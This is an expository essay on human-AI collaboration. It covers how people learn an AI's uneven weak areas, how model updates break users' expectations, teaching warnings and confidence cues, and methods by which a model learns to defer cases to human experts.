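A 2023 field experiment shows what can happen when skilled workers misjudge such a system. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. One group worked on 18 tasks for developing and selling a new product, all of which GPT-4 could handle. In that group, consultants with access to GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 40% higher.

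The researchers designed another task to fall just outside GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed to point to one answer, but details in the interviews changed it. Having GPT-4 made the consultants less likely to get this right. About 84% of those without it did, compared with 60–70% of those who had it.

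The consultants could not tell from the tasks themselves which ones the model could do well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the irregular line between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. The consultants had only a short session with the model, so the experiment measured how people behave before they have had much chance to learn. More practice might have helped them.

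GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably solve the brand problem, but their abilities are still uneven. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, describe modern systems as failing at some things people find easy while doing superhuman work on others. They tested whether such failures put people off. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

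Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The complexity of the diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference. Participants bid 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

This is mildly good news, because it suggests that people don't reject a machine just for being weak in unexpected places. But we can't tell from an average bid whether they learned where those places were. A participant who had noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, which might leave the average unchanged. Bids also fell only slightly as errors increased. A rise in the failure rate from 10% to 50% cuts the expected reward from 45 cents to 25, yet bids dropped by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions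 for the tool, so they may not have expected the success rate they had watched, but the small drop is consistent with the slow updating in the Biswas experiment.

Researchers have paid more attention to how many errors a machine makes than to the pattern of those errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) therefore set out to compare different patterns. The Marvin experiments remain the clearest evidence here that the pattern matters as well as the number.

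### When an update moves the weak area

Another obstacle is that machines change. A consultant who had carefully learned GPT-4's limits in 2023 would find much of that knowledge useless with today's models. Updates to a model can also make some of what a user has learned about it outdated, sometimes without the user noticing.

Suppose that a doctor has worked for a year with a readmission classifier that is right 95% of the time, and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues use this example to show that a better classifier can make a worse partner. They propose measuring the problem with a compatibility score:

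*compatibility* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. In the doctor's case, the old classifier gets 950 of every 1,000 patients right and the new one gets 20 wrong. If all 20 errors are new, the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. The score is this high even though all 20 patients belong to the group that the doctor has stopped checking. It weights all new errors equally, but a few errors in cases people no longer check can do more harm than many in cases they still check.

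Bansal and colleagues also define an update as locally compatible with a particular user if the new version is right on every case where the user trusted the old version and the old version was right. Developers with many users can rarely track what each one believes about the system, so the broader score is more practical.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers used Marvin again. Players had 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. Some players got a compatible update. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Compatible updates raised scores, but players with incompatible updates did worse than they would have if Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn a new pattern of failures.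 Their performance dropped after the update and then levelled off.

With the same payoffs, a player with an outdated mental model can earn less than a player with none. Suppose that the old Marvin failed on 20 of 100 objects and the new one fails on 15 others. A player who keeps the old mental model will compute the 20 and accept the remaining 80, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong. That earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, compared with 320 before the update. A player who had learned nothing and accepted everything would now earn 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents.

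Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. It adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer, and the loss takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

*total loss* = *L* + *λ* × *D*.

Here *L* is the ordinary loss. *D* equals *L* on cases that the old version got right and zero on all others, and the developer chooses *λ*. With *λ* = 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice as much as the same error on any other case. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its confidence was poorly calibrated.

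They tested the method on data about reoffending, loans and hospital deaths. For each dataset, they trained an old version of the model on 200 examples and a new version on 5,000, at first without the extra term. The table gives each version's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who died, above a randomly chosen negative one.

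| Prediction | Logistic regression, old → new | Compatibility | Neural network, old → new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay a loan | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new version ranked cases better than the old one, but each made errors on at least 24% of the cases the old one had got right. Where compatibility was 0.40, meaning the new version kept only 40% of the old one's correct answers, some of these errors may come from a loss of overall accuracy. Ranking can improve while the share of correct yes-or-no answers falls, and a new version with this compatibility can be right more often than the old one only if the old one was right on less than 62.5% of cases.

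With the extra term, developers could make the logistic regression models noticeably more compatible with little loss in performance. Pushing compatibility towards its maximum reduced performance much more. A developer whose users have spent years learning how a system behaves might reasonably accept some of that loss, while one with mostly new users would have less reason to.

Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined updates to several families of open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for negative flips, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The share of correct answers lost this way is one minus the compatibility score. In the update from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, for instance, the answer to a question about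 the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey.

On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each update lost between 10 and 17 of those, or between 8% and 40%. These are small models answering without extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current systems. Isolated losses may also matter less to a user than the totals suggest, because nobody's mental model covers single questions. Losses do the most damage when they cluster in a kind of case where people have learned to trust the machine, and totals don't show clustering.

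Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of likely flips. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how much the two versions disagreed often added more on harder mathematics and programming. No sign was best for every task or every update, but some were good enough to support a trial system that sent risky questions back to the old model. Other remedies act during training or combine several models, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that keep the old version's predictions and choose between old and new case by case. All of these have drawbacks, if only the expense of running two models.

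An easier step is to tell people that the machine has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other research in which a simple notice of an update helped repair trust after failures. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) used chat logs to follow 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggests that a new model may prompt users to start exploring again. But those people had chosen the new model and knew it was new. Someone whose provider changes the model without notice has no such prompt, and may discover the new weak areas only by trusting the machine there.

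## Does telling people about a machine's weak areas help?

Learning a machine's weak areas by trial and error is slow, and an update to the machine can make that knowledge outdated. An alternative is to tell people where the machine fails. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report that this helps people who control a constantly changing process with advice from an AI.

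Other experiments have had mixed results. For a warning to help, someone has to find the weak area and describe it so that people can recognise it. Even then, the warning helps only if people have a better option there than accepting the machine's answer.

### A decision tree of mistakes

One way to find weak areas is to train a second, simpler model to predict when the first one errs. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, did this for a classifier that used census data, such as age, education and working hours, to predict whether a Californian earned more than $80,000. They ran the classifier on people whose income they knew, labelled each prediction right or wrong, and trained a decision tree on those labels. A decision tree sorts people into groups by their answers to a series of simple questions, such as whether they are over 40 and then whether they work more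 than 50 hours a week. If the classifier is often wrong about a group, the answers that define the group describe a weak area.

This tree was too big to teach, with 517 nodes and up to ten questions in a row, so the researchers showed participants only one number from it, the classifier's accuracy on similar people, alongside its overall accuracy of 80%. The tree was also not very good at spotting the classifier's mistakes. After the researchers balanced the data so that right and wrong predictions were equally common, their best tree was correct 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This may be partly because they trained it on the same people as the classifier, which made only half as many errors on those people as on new ones.

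In the experiment, 272 people judged 40 cases each and saw the right answer after each one. Those without any help scored 78.0% on average. People who saw the classifier's prediction scored 79.0%, and those who also knew its overall accuracy scored 79.6%, but both differences from the group without help could be due to chance. People who saw the classifier's accuracy on similar people scored 81.5%, and those who saw its own confidence scored 82.5%. Both groups did significantly better than people without help. Their averages were also slightly above the classifier's 80%, although the researchers didn't test that difference. The comparisons with people without help are weaker because that group took part in a separate batch and may have differed from the others.

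The tree therefore did no better than a confidence score that the classifier already produced. Both cues could also mislead people. The researchers chose the cases so that the cues were low for half of the classifier's errors and high for the other half. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, people who also saw either cue accepted fewer errors when the cue was low and more when it was high.

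### From pictures to a rule

Teaching people about a machine's weak area is only worthwhile if some of them don't already know about it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for kinds of cases in which people should rely on the machine more, or less, than they already do. In the main task, participants said whether a blurred photo taken from a car contained a traffic light.

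They began by recording how 25 people did the task, first alone and then with the machine's help. Software then converted each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, a region is the set of all pictures within some distance of a central point. For each candidate region, an algorithm considers two rules, "use the machine's answer" and "ignore it", and calculates

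*gain* = errors under people's present habits − errors under the new rule.

Suppose a region contains 40 pictures and people currently get 10 of them wrong. The machine gets 4 wrong, and people who ignored it would get 12 wrong. Measured in errors avoided, "use the machine's answer" has a gain of 6 and "ignore it" has a gain of −2, so the algorithm picks the first. It also gives priority to medium-sized regions where the same choice is best for most pictures.

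At this point the rule is only a set of coordinates, and a language model has to put it into words. The model receives captions for 15 pictures inside the region and 5 outside it, and writes a sentence to tell the two groups apart. For one region, its first attempt described a highway at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. It didn't say the road was empty, because the captions mentioned cars in pictures that had them but didn't note when there were none.

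To improve the sentence, the algorithm finds the picture that fits it best from outside the region and the picture that fits it worst from inside. In this example, the outside picture showed a city street at night with a lot of cars. The language model received both new captions and tried again. After another round, its description was "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions". With the invented numbers above, the finished rule would be to use the machine's answer on clear, uncongested highways at night.

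The comparison with outside pictures makes the descriptions more precise. When the researchers left it out, the language model described a set of pictures of apples as "fruit".

### A short course

Mozannar and colleagues taught these rules in a short course. In each lesson, participants judged a picture from one region and found out whether they and the machine had been right. They then saw the rule, how accurate people and the machine were in that region, and more pictures from it. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

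The researchers tried a second task, multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, with answers and short explanations from GPT-3.5. The table shows the average scores. Some groups saw the relevant rule next to each case, either instead of the course or after it.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with machine | 77.2% | 75.0% |
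| Person with machine, after the course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with machine, rules on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with machine, course and rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

For traffic lights, the course raised the team's score by 5.4 points (*p* = 0.04 after correcting for multiple comparisons). Teams with the course did better than either partner alone, which is synergy, while teams without it did slightly worse than either. A simpler course, with regions from a different algorithm and no descriptions, produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the benefit.

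For exam questions, the course made no difference. I think this is mainly because people had no good alternative to the machine's answer. In the Marvin game, a player who distrusted Marvin could press a button that was always right. Here, a participant who distrusted GPT-3.5 had to answer alone, and people working alone were about 20 points less accurate. Learning that GPT-3.5 gets only 60% of the questions in some subject right doesn't help someone who would get 50%. Mozannar and colleagues also cite the size of this gap and note that GPT-3.5's explanations often showed uncertainty, so participants already had some warning.

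Showing the rules on screen without the course may even have done harm. These teams scored lower on the exam questions than the machine alone, and participants took about six seconds longer per question. The evidence that they scored lower than teams with no rules is weak, though (*p* = 0.10 after correction).

### Why the course failed with a language model

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tests three possible explanations for this negative result. GPT-3.5 might have had no weak areas worth teaching, the descriptions might have been poor, or the team's score might have been the wrong measure.

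To decide whether a group of questions is worth a warning, they use two numbers:

*coverage* = the machine's errors in the group / all its errors

*error ratio* = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the machine gets at least one question in three wrong. By this standard, GPT-3.5 had many weak areas, including all five mathematics subjects they examined. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, five types of problem counted as weak areas and together accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one such type, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but if better models make more scattered errors, a short list of warnings will cover fewer of them.

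The standard doesn't consider how well the person would do on the same questions. A machine with an error ratio of *e* is right on 1/(1 + *e*) of the questions in the group, so at 0.5 it is right on 67%. Someone who can correctly answer only half of those questions should keep using the machine, unless they can look up the answer or ask an expert.

The problem more likely lay in the descriptions. Stringham and colleagues rated how well several methods recovered known weak areas, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The algorithm from the 2023 course scored 3.25 at best, and descriptions that score 3 often omit something important. Simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better, with scores between about 2.9 and 4.5. The comparison puts the older algorithm at a slight disadvantage, because it was designed to find differences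 between people and machines but was used here to find machine errors alone.

In a final test with a different measure, the researchers asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. Participants then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and judged the same questions again. After studying them, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when GPT-3.5 would fail. People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and those with it improved by 11.

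This suggests that the original course may have improved people's mental models without improving the team's score. The evidence is limited because everyone saw the same questions twice and no group repeated them without being taught. Participants' predictions also got worse on four subjects. The share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions that didn't really fit them.

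All of this concerns GPT-3.5, whose weak areas reveal little about those of current models. There seems to be no comparable experiment yet with a language model from 2026.

### Confidence, case by case

When a cue appears with each case, people don't have to memorise rules and decide which one applies. The cue is usually the machine's confidence. People often find probabilities hard to use, so percentages may not be the best format. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests simple categories such as low, medium and high.

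Confidence cues raised scores in the 2025 income experiment but did not raise them in an earlier one on a similar task. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, with help from a model that was right on 70% of the cases. People working alone scored 72.1%, and those who saw the model's prediction and its confidence scored 72.0%. The confidence cue made people agree with the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The results may differ because participants in the 2025 experiment saw the right answer after every case, so they could learn what the confidence numbers meant.

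A confidence cue also doesn't show how well the person would do on the same case. Ma and colleagues' model got 6 of its 10 low-confidence cases right, so a person taking over all ten would need to get at least 7 right to improve on it. If the machine's confidence is low because a case is hard for everyone, the person may do no better. Even perfectly calibrated confidence can add little when both partners tend to fail on the same cases.

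Ma and colleagues therefore estimated the person's chance of being right as well. Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. Software inferred a set of if-then rules from these answers, such as predicting a high income for people with many years of education, and the participant corrected them. For a new case, the software finds the 10 most similar cases with known answers, uses the rules to predict what the participant would have said about each, and checks those predictions against the truth. The estimate is the average over the 10 cases of

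*w* × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5,

where *w* = 2/(2 + *distance*). Close matches count almost fully, while distant ones pull the estimate towards 50%, the result of guessing. If all 10 cases are at a distance of 2, then *w* is 0.5. A participant who would get 8 of them right has an estimated chance of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%.

In a preliminary test with 30 people, the researchers looked at cases that only one partner got right. Comparing the two estimates picked the correct partner in 76.4% of them. The simpler rule of trusting the machine whenever its confidence was above 70% was right in 66.7%.

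The main experiment, with 293 people, tested three ways of using the comparison. One group saw both estimates side by side and scored 75.8%. A second group had to answer before seeing the model's prediction whenever their own estimate was higher, and scored 76.7%. A third group saw an explanation but not the prediction in those cases, and scored 75.4%. All three groups scored higher on average than the model or people working alone. Only the second group did clearly better than the group with the confidence cue (*p* = 0.03). The evidence for the other two was weaker (*p* = 0.08 for both).

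The improvement came mostly from people rejecting more of the model's errors. They didn't accept noticeably more of its correct answers, and there was little room to do so, because people working alone already got about 80% of those cases right. Together with the overall scores, that figure implies roughly the following for every 100 cases:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 56 | 16 |
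| **Person wrong** | 14 | 14 |

The maximum is therefore about 86, and the three groups achieved between a quarter and a third of the possible improvement over people working alone.

People also have to believe the estimates. Of the 59 participants who saw them side by side, 19 said they followed whichever was higher, while 15 said they ignored both. Some reasonably doubted that software could judge their ability from so few answers.

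A more basic problem with language models is that their confidence may not match their accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that recent major releases came without explicit calibration tests. It also cites evidence that users overestimate a model's accuracy when they can't see its uncertainty, and recommends training models to express their confidence in ordinary language. Phrases such as "I'm confident that" would help only if the model were right more often when it used them.

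### When a warning backfires

A warning can do harm if it is too broad. Suppose that a machine answers 200 questions and gets 40 wrong, and that a person would get 60% of any group of questions right. Two possible warnings cover different groups:

| Warning | Machine right | Machine wrong | Coverage | Error ratio | Person right | Effect of the person taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | 10 | 25% | 2 | 9 | +4 |
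| Broad | 90 | 30 | 75% | 0.33 | 72 | −18 |

The broad warning covers three times as many errors, but a person who obeys it ends up with 18 fewer correct answers overall. Stringham and colleagues give "complex problem solving" as an example of a description that could cover many errors but also many correct answers. A narrow warning has the same effect if people apply it too widely, as they seem to have done with the moral scenarios.

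Making warnings more precise usually makes them longer or more numerous, and people have to remember them. The tree of mistakes is an extreme case, but even the traffic-light course had ten regions. None of these experiments varied the number of rules, so it's unclear how many rules a person can use. They also didn't test whether people still remembered the rules weeks later.

Warnings can also reduce trust in a machine that people already underrate. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. After the first ten reviews, participants estimated on average that it had got only 5.8 right. Most participants then did a debugging exercise with eight more reviews. The AI highlighted the words that had influenced its answer, and participants corrected the highlights, judged whether the answer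 was right, and received feedback. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to rely on the AI.

The exercise didn't make participants' estimates of the AI any more accurate. On the next ten reviews, their own accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. This rate fell more among people who saw the AI's mistakes first, from 39% to 29%. However, the changes did not differ significantly between the groups, including one that skipped the exercise, so tiredness or chance may explain some of the decline.

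The choice of examples probably didn't help. He and colleagues deliberately included as many wrong answers as right ones to encourage a critical attitude, so participants who already underestimated the AI saw it fail half the time. It might have been better for them to see the AI's mistakes in their true proportion, or at least to be told that it was usually right.

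## Can the machine decide which cases to hand to a person?

Warnings and confidence cues leave the person to decide when to rely on the machine, and people may ignore them or apply them too widely. The machine can instead make that decision, answering some cases itself and handing the rest to a person.

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold. The machine answers when its confidence is at least, say, 80%, and otherwise passes the case to a person. C. K. Chow studied rules of this kind in the 1950s, for programs that could decline to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains that a threshold makes sense if passing on a case always carries the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for passing a case on, the machine should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below *c*, so the threshold is 1 − *c*.

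A constant cost implies that the person is equally reliable on every case. If that isn't true, a better rule is to hand over a case when

*person's chance of being right* − *cost of asking* > *machine's chance of being right*.

If the penalty for asking is 0.05, asking is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points.

Suppose that a website uses a machine and a moderator to find abusive posts. On one day it receives 100 posts in unfamiliar slang and 100 sarcastic ones:

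| | Machine right | Person right | 80% threshold | Comparing both partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 posts in slang | 60 | 50 | Person answers | Machine answers |
| 100 sarcastic posts | 85 | 97 | Machine answers | Person answers |
| Total right | | | 135 | 157 |

Both rules give the moderator 100 posts, but the threshold picks the wrong ones because the machine is weak on slang and the moderator is even weaker.

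### Who delegates better?

Comparing the partners on every case requires a lot of information about the person. A cruder rule that needs only the person's average accuracy can still work well. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, used such a rule to compare machines that delegate to people with people who delegate to machines.

In the experiment, 449 people saw 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible answers for each. The machine was a Google image classifier that gives every answer a score, roughly the chance that it is right. Some participants worked alone. Others knew the machine's overall accuracy and could press a button to let it answer, without seeing its answer. When the machine delegated, it handed a person every photograph where its best score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working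 alone.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the machine | 74.0% |
| Machine alone | 77.0% |
| Machine that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Ceiling | 89.9% |

By delegating to people, the machine gained 10 of the 12.9 points available. Only 3 of the 146 pairs scored lower than the machine alone. The exact threshold for delegating hardly mattered, since any value between 65% and 81% gave a team score above 84%. When people could delegate to the machine instead, they scored lower than the machine alone, and their small lead over people who couldn't delegate could be due to chance.

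Participants were more likely to delegate the photographs they felt unsure about, so a dislike of machines doesn't explain this. The problem was that their doubts were often misplaced. Among photographs that at least 70% of people got right, participants delegated the harder ones more often, but among the other 41, how often they delegated was unrelated to difficulty.

In a follow-up, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate every photograph they rated below 4, and the software did this automatically for another group. These groups delegated about 34% of the photographs, compared with 13% for people without advice. But their accuracy was only 76.7% and 77.5%, compared with 74.8% for people without advice, and about the same as the machine's alone.

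Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack metaknowledge, an accurate sense of what they know, and therefore misjudge their weak areas. That seems right for the hardest photographs. Some are probably hard because they look like something else, and a person who mistakes one breed of dog for another may feel no doubt. But people had some idea of their abilities. In the group without advice, the answers that participants kept were right 43% of the time when they were least certain and 87% when they were most certain.

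Feedback after each photograph didn't improve people's delegation, but this may not have been a fair test because participants in that experiment were right only about 54% of the time. Experience may not reliably improve delegation either. Zhao and Gao (2025), in *Experts, Novices, and AI*, found that expertise in managing investments helped people delegate to AI when conditions were uncertain but hindered them when there was little uncertainty.

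The machine also kept its advantage on a harder test, in which the researchers blurred the photographs. Its accuracy fell to 54%, while people working alone got 48% right. With a threshold of 50%, the team would have scored about 63%. The researchers found that threshold with hindsight, but the team would have beaten both partners at every threshold below 95%.

However, the researchers calculated the machine's results afterwards. Participants classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers used their answers wherever the machine would have delegated, so nobody worked through a batch made up entirely of cases the machine had passed on. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a separate experiment by Hemmer and colleagues tested real delegation and found that people performed better and were more satisfied when a machine delegated to them, whether or not they knew about it.

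A threshold also works only if the machine's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a machine with calibrated confidence is 95% confident on 75 cases and 35% confident on 25 others, which makes it 80% accurate overall. If a person is right 70% of the time on every kind of case, deferring the 25 raises the team's accuracy to about 89%. Image classifiers seem to provide confidence that is useful in this way, whereas the teams in Shi and colleagues' study did slightly worse than the better partner on a broad set of questions.

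### Learning to defer

To compare the partners case by case, the machine has to learn from past cases which kinds each partner tends to get right. David Madras and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2018, called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag developed a version that many later methods build on.

The system has two parts: a classifier, which produces the machine's answer, and a routing function *r*, which is 0 when the machine answers and 1 when the person does. Each training example consists of a case, the true answer and the person's answer. Let *M* be 1 if the machine is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *P* be the same for the person. Then

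*loss* = (1 − *r*) × *M* + *r* × *P*.

Only the partner who answers can add to the loss, so the average loss over all cases is the team's error rate. A designer can include a penalty for asking the person by adding *r* × *c*. With this loss, the best possible system follows the comparison rule exactly.

This loss is hard to minimise directly. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the loss. But this loss counts errors, so it jumps when an answer or a routing decision flips and otherwise stays the same. Most small adjustments therefore leave it unchanged, which gives the training process almost no information about which direction would lower it.

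The usual solution is a surrogate, a smooth loss that is easier to minimise and leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "ask the person" as one more possible answer. For a scan that may show a tumour, the network produces three shares that add up to 1, one each for "tumour", "no tumour" and "ask". The loss on each training example is

−log(*share of the true answer*) − *R* × log(*share of "ask"*),

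where *R* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if the person was wrong. The smaller a share, the larger its term in the loss, so training pushes up whichever shares appear in the formula. If the radiologist was wrong, it pushes up only the true answer. If the radiologist was right, it pushes up both the true answer and "ask", which then compete because the shares have a fixed total. On a new scan, the machine defers if "ask" has the largest share.

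Suppose that 60% of a group of scans the network cannot distinguish show a tumour, and that the radiologist reads 80% of the group correctly. The average loss is lowest when the shares for "tumour", "no tumour" and "ask" are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.8, which makes them 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. "Ask" has the largest share, so the machine defers. If the radiologist read only half of these scans correctly, the shares would be 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the machine would answer "tumour". Both decisions match the comparison rule. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this match holds in general, a property called consistency.

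Other plausible surrogates can fail badly. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted the 2018 loss to a set of small photographs, the system learned never to defer. The classifier fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its loss approached zero while the person's stayed the same.

A simpler method is to train one model to do the task and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compare the two models' confidence. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this leads to the same decisions as the surrogate. In tests on photographs with simulated experts, the surrogate did about 1 percentage point better on average. The gap was much larger when training data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs, the surrogate scored 70% and separate training 62%. On a set of offensive tweets, the two methods were about equally accurate. A developer can also leave an existing model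 unchanged and learn only a routing rule for it, as a medical system called CoDoC does.

The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. The simulated expert's gap was only 3 points. But when the system compared the two partners' confidence, the team's gap was 45 points, worse than either partner's. The surrogate's gap wasn't significantly smaller. A developer therefore has to check the finished team for unfairness, not just each partner separately.

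Researchers have since found weaknesses in the surrogate, including that its shares are awkward to interpret as probabilities. In the example with the scans, the share of 0.44 for "ask" corresponds to an 80% chance that the radiologist is right, because 0.44/(1 − 0.44) is about 0.8. If the share rises above 0.5, this formula gives a chance of more than 100%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lists later methods that address poor calibration and other problems.

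Consistency is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it assumes a network that can represent any rule, which real networks can't. A consistent surrogate can miss a perfect way to divide the cases even when the network can represent it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that earlier surrogates for several experts had this flaw even when there was only one.

### The most accurate machine may not be the best partner

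Once a person handles some of the cases, the machine no longer needs to be good at all of them. Suppose that a company can choose between two machines to work with the same person:

| | 50 cases that are easy for people | 50 cases that are hard for people | Right alone | Right in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 48 | 25 | 73 | |
| Machine A | 45 | 35 | 80 | 83 |
| Machine B | 30 | 42 | 72 | 90 |

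In either team, the person takes the easy cases and the machine takes the hard ones. Machine B is less accurate overall than Machine A, and slightly less accurate than the person, but it is the better partner because its mistakes are mostly on the easy cases, which the person takes.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, developed ways to train a machine like B. In one of them, the network produces its own answer and a number *q* between 0 and 1, which is the weight given to the person's answer. During training, the loss is

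*error of the blend* + *c* × *q*,

where the blend is *q* parts the person's answer and 1 − *q* parts the machine's, and *c* is the cost of asking. If *q* is 0.9 for some case, the machine's answer makes up only a tenth of the blend. Getting it wrong barely affects the loss, so training concentrates on cases where *q* is low.

Once in use, the machine must either ask the person or answer alone. It asks if *q* is greater than (1 − *q*) times its own confidence. With *q* at 0.4, for example, it asks when it is 60% confident, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is less than 0.4. It answers alone when it is 90% confident, because 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is more than 0.4.

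Wilder and colleagues compared this joint training with the usual approach of training the most accurate model and then adding a routing rule. One task was to sort galaxies into five classes with the help of volunteers. The other was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using slides that pathologists had judged under time pressure. They scored each approach by its total penalty for wrong answers and for questions to people.

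The benefit depended heavily on the size of the model. In a version that estimates the value of asking a person from probabilities, joint training reduced the total loss on galaxies by an average of 39% for the simplest model and 9% for larger ones. On the slides, the average reductions were about 5% for the simplest model and 2% or less for larger ones. A small model can't fit every kind of case, so it matters more which ones it gets right. Joint training also helped more when missing a cancer was penalized twice as heavily as a false alarm.

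The pathologists made 68% of their errors on 10% of the slides. Ordinary training produced a model with a 29% error rate on those slides, whereas the jointly trained model got them all right. In exchange, it did worse on a group of slides where the pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, joint training lowered the total cost by 2%. There were only 127 slides, though, so the pathologists' weak area contained about 13, and the perfect score may be partly luck.

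Mozannar and Sontag found a similar effect in simulations with very simple models. A model that learned to answer only the cases the expert got wrong, and to defer the rest, beat separately trained models by an average of 6.4 percentage points. But a machine that depends on the person for easy cases will do badly on them if the person is absent.

### People differ, and they change

All these methods require data on how a person did on past cases, and that data is often scarce. Many hospitals have thousands of scans with a confirmed diagnosis, but the radiologist now on duty has read fewer of them without help. Mozannar and Sontag dealt with this by training a model on 5,000 photographs that people had labelled to predict a person's errors, then using its predictions to fill in the missing data for another 50,000. Their system scored 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for separately trained models.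 The simulated person was already right 95.2% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

A rule learned for one person may also suit another badly. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses cases with many different experts and few examples from each. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes an earlier solution, which is to train a system on a range of experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small set of that expert's answers. The paper proposes a different method that avoids retraining and relies on conformal prediction, a technique that replaces a machine's single answer with a set of answers likely to include the right one.

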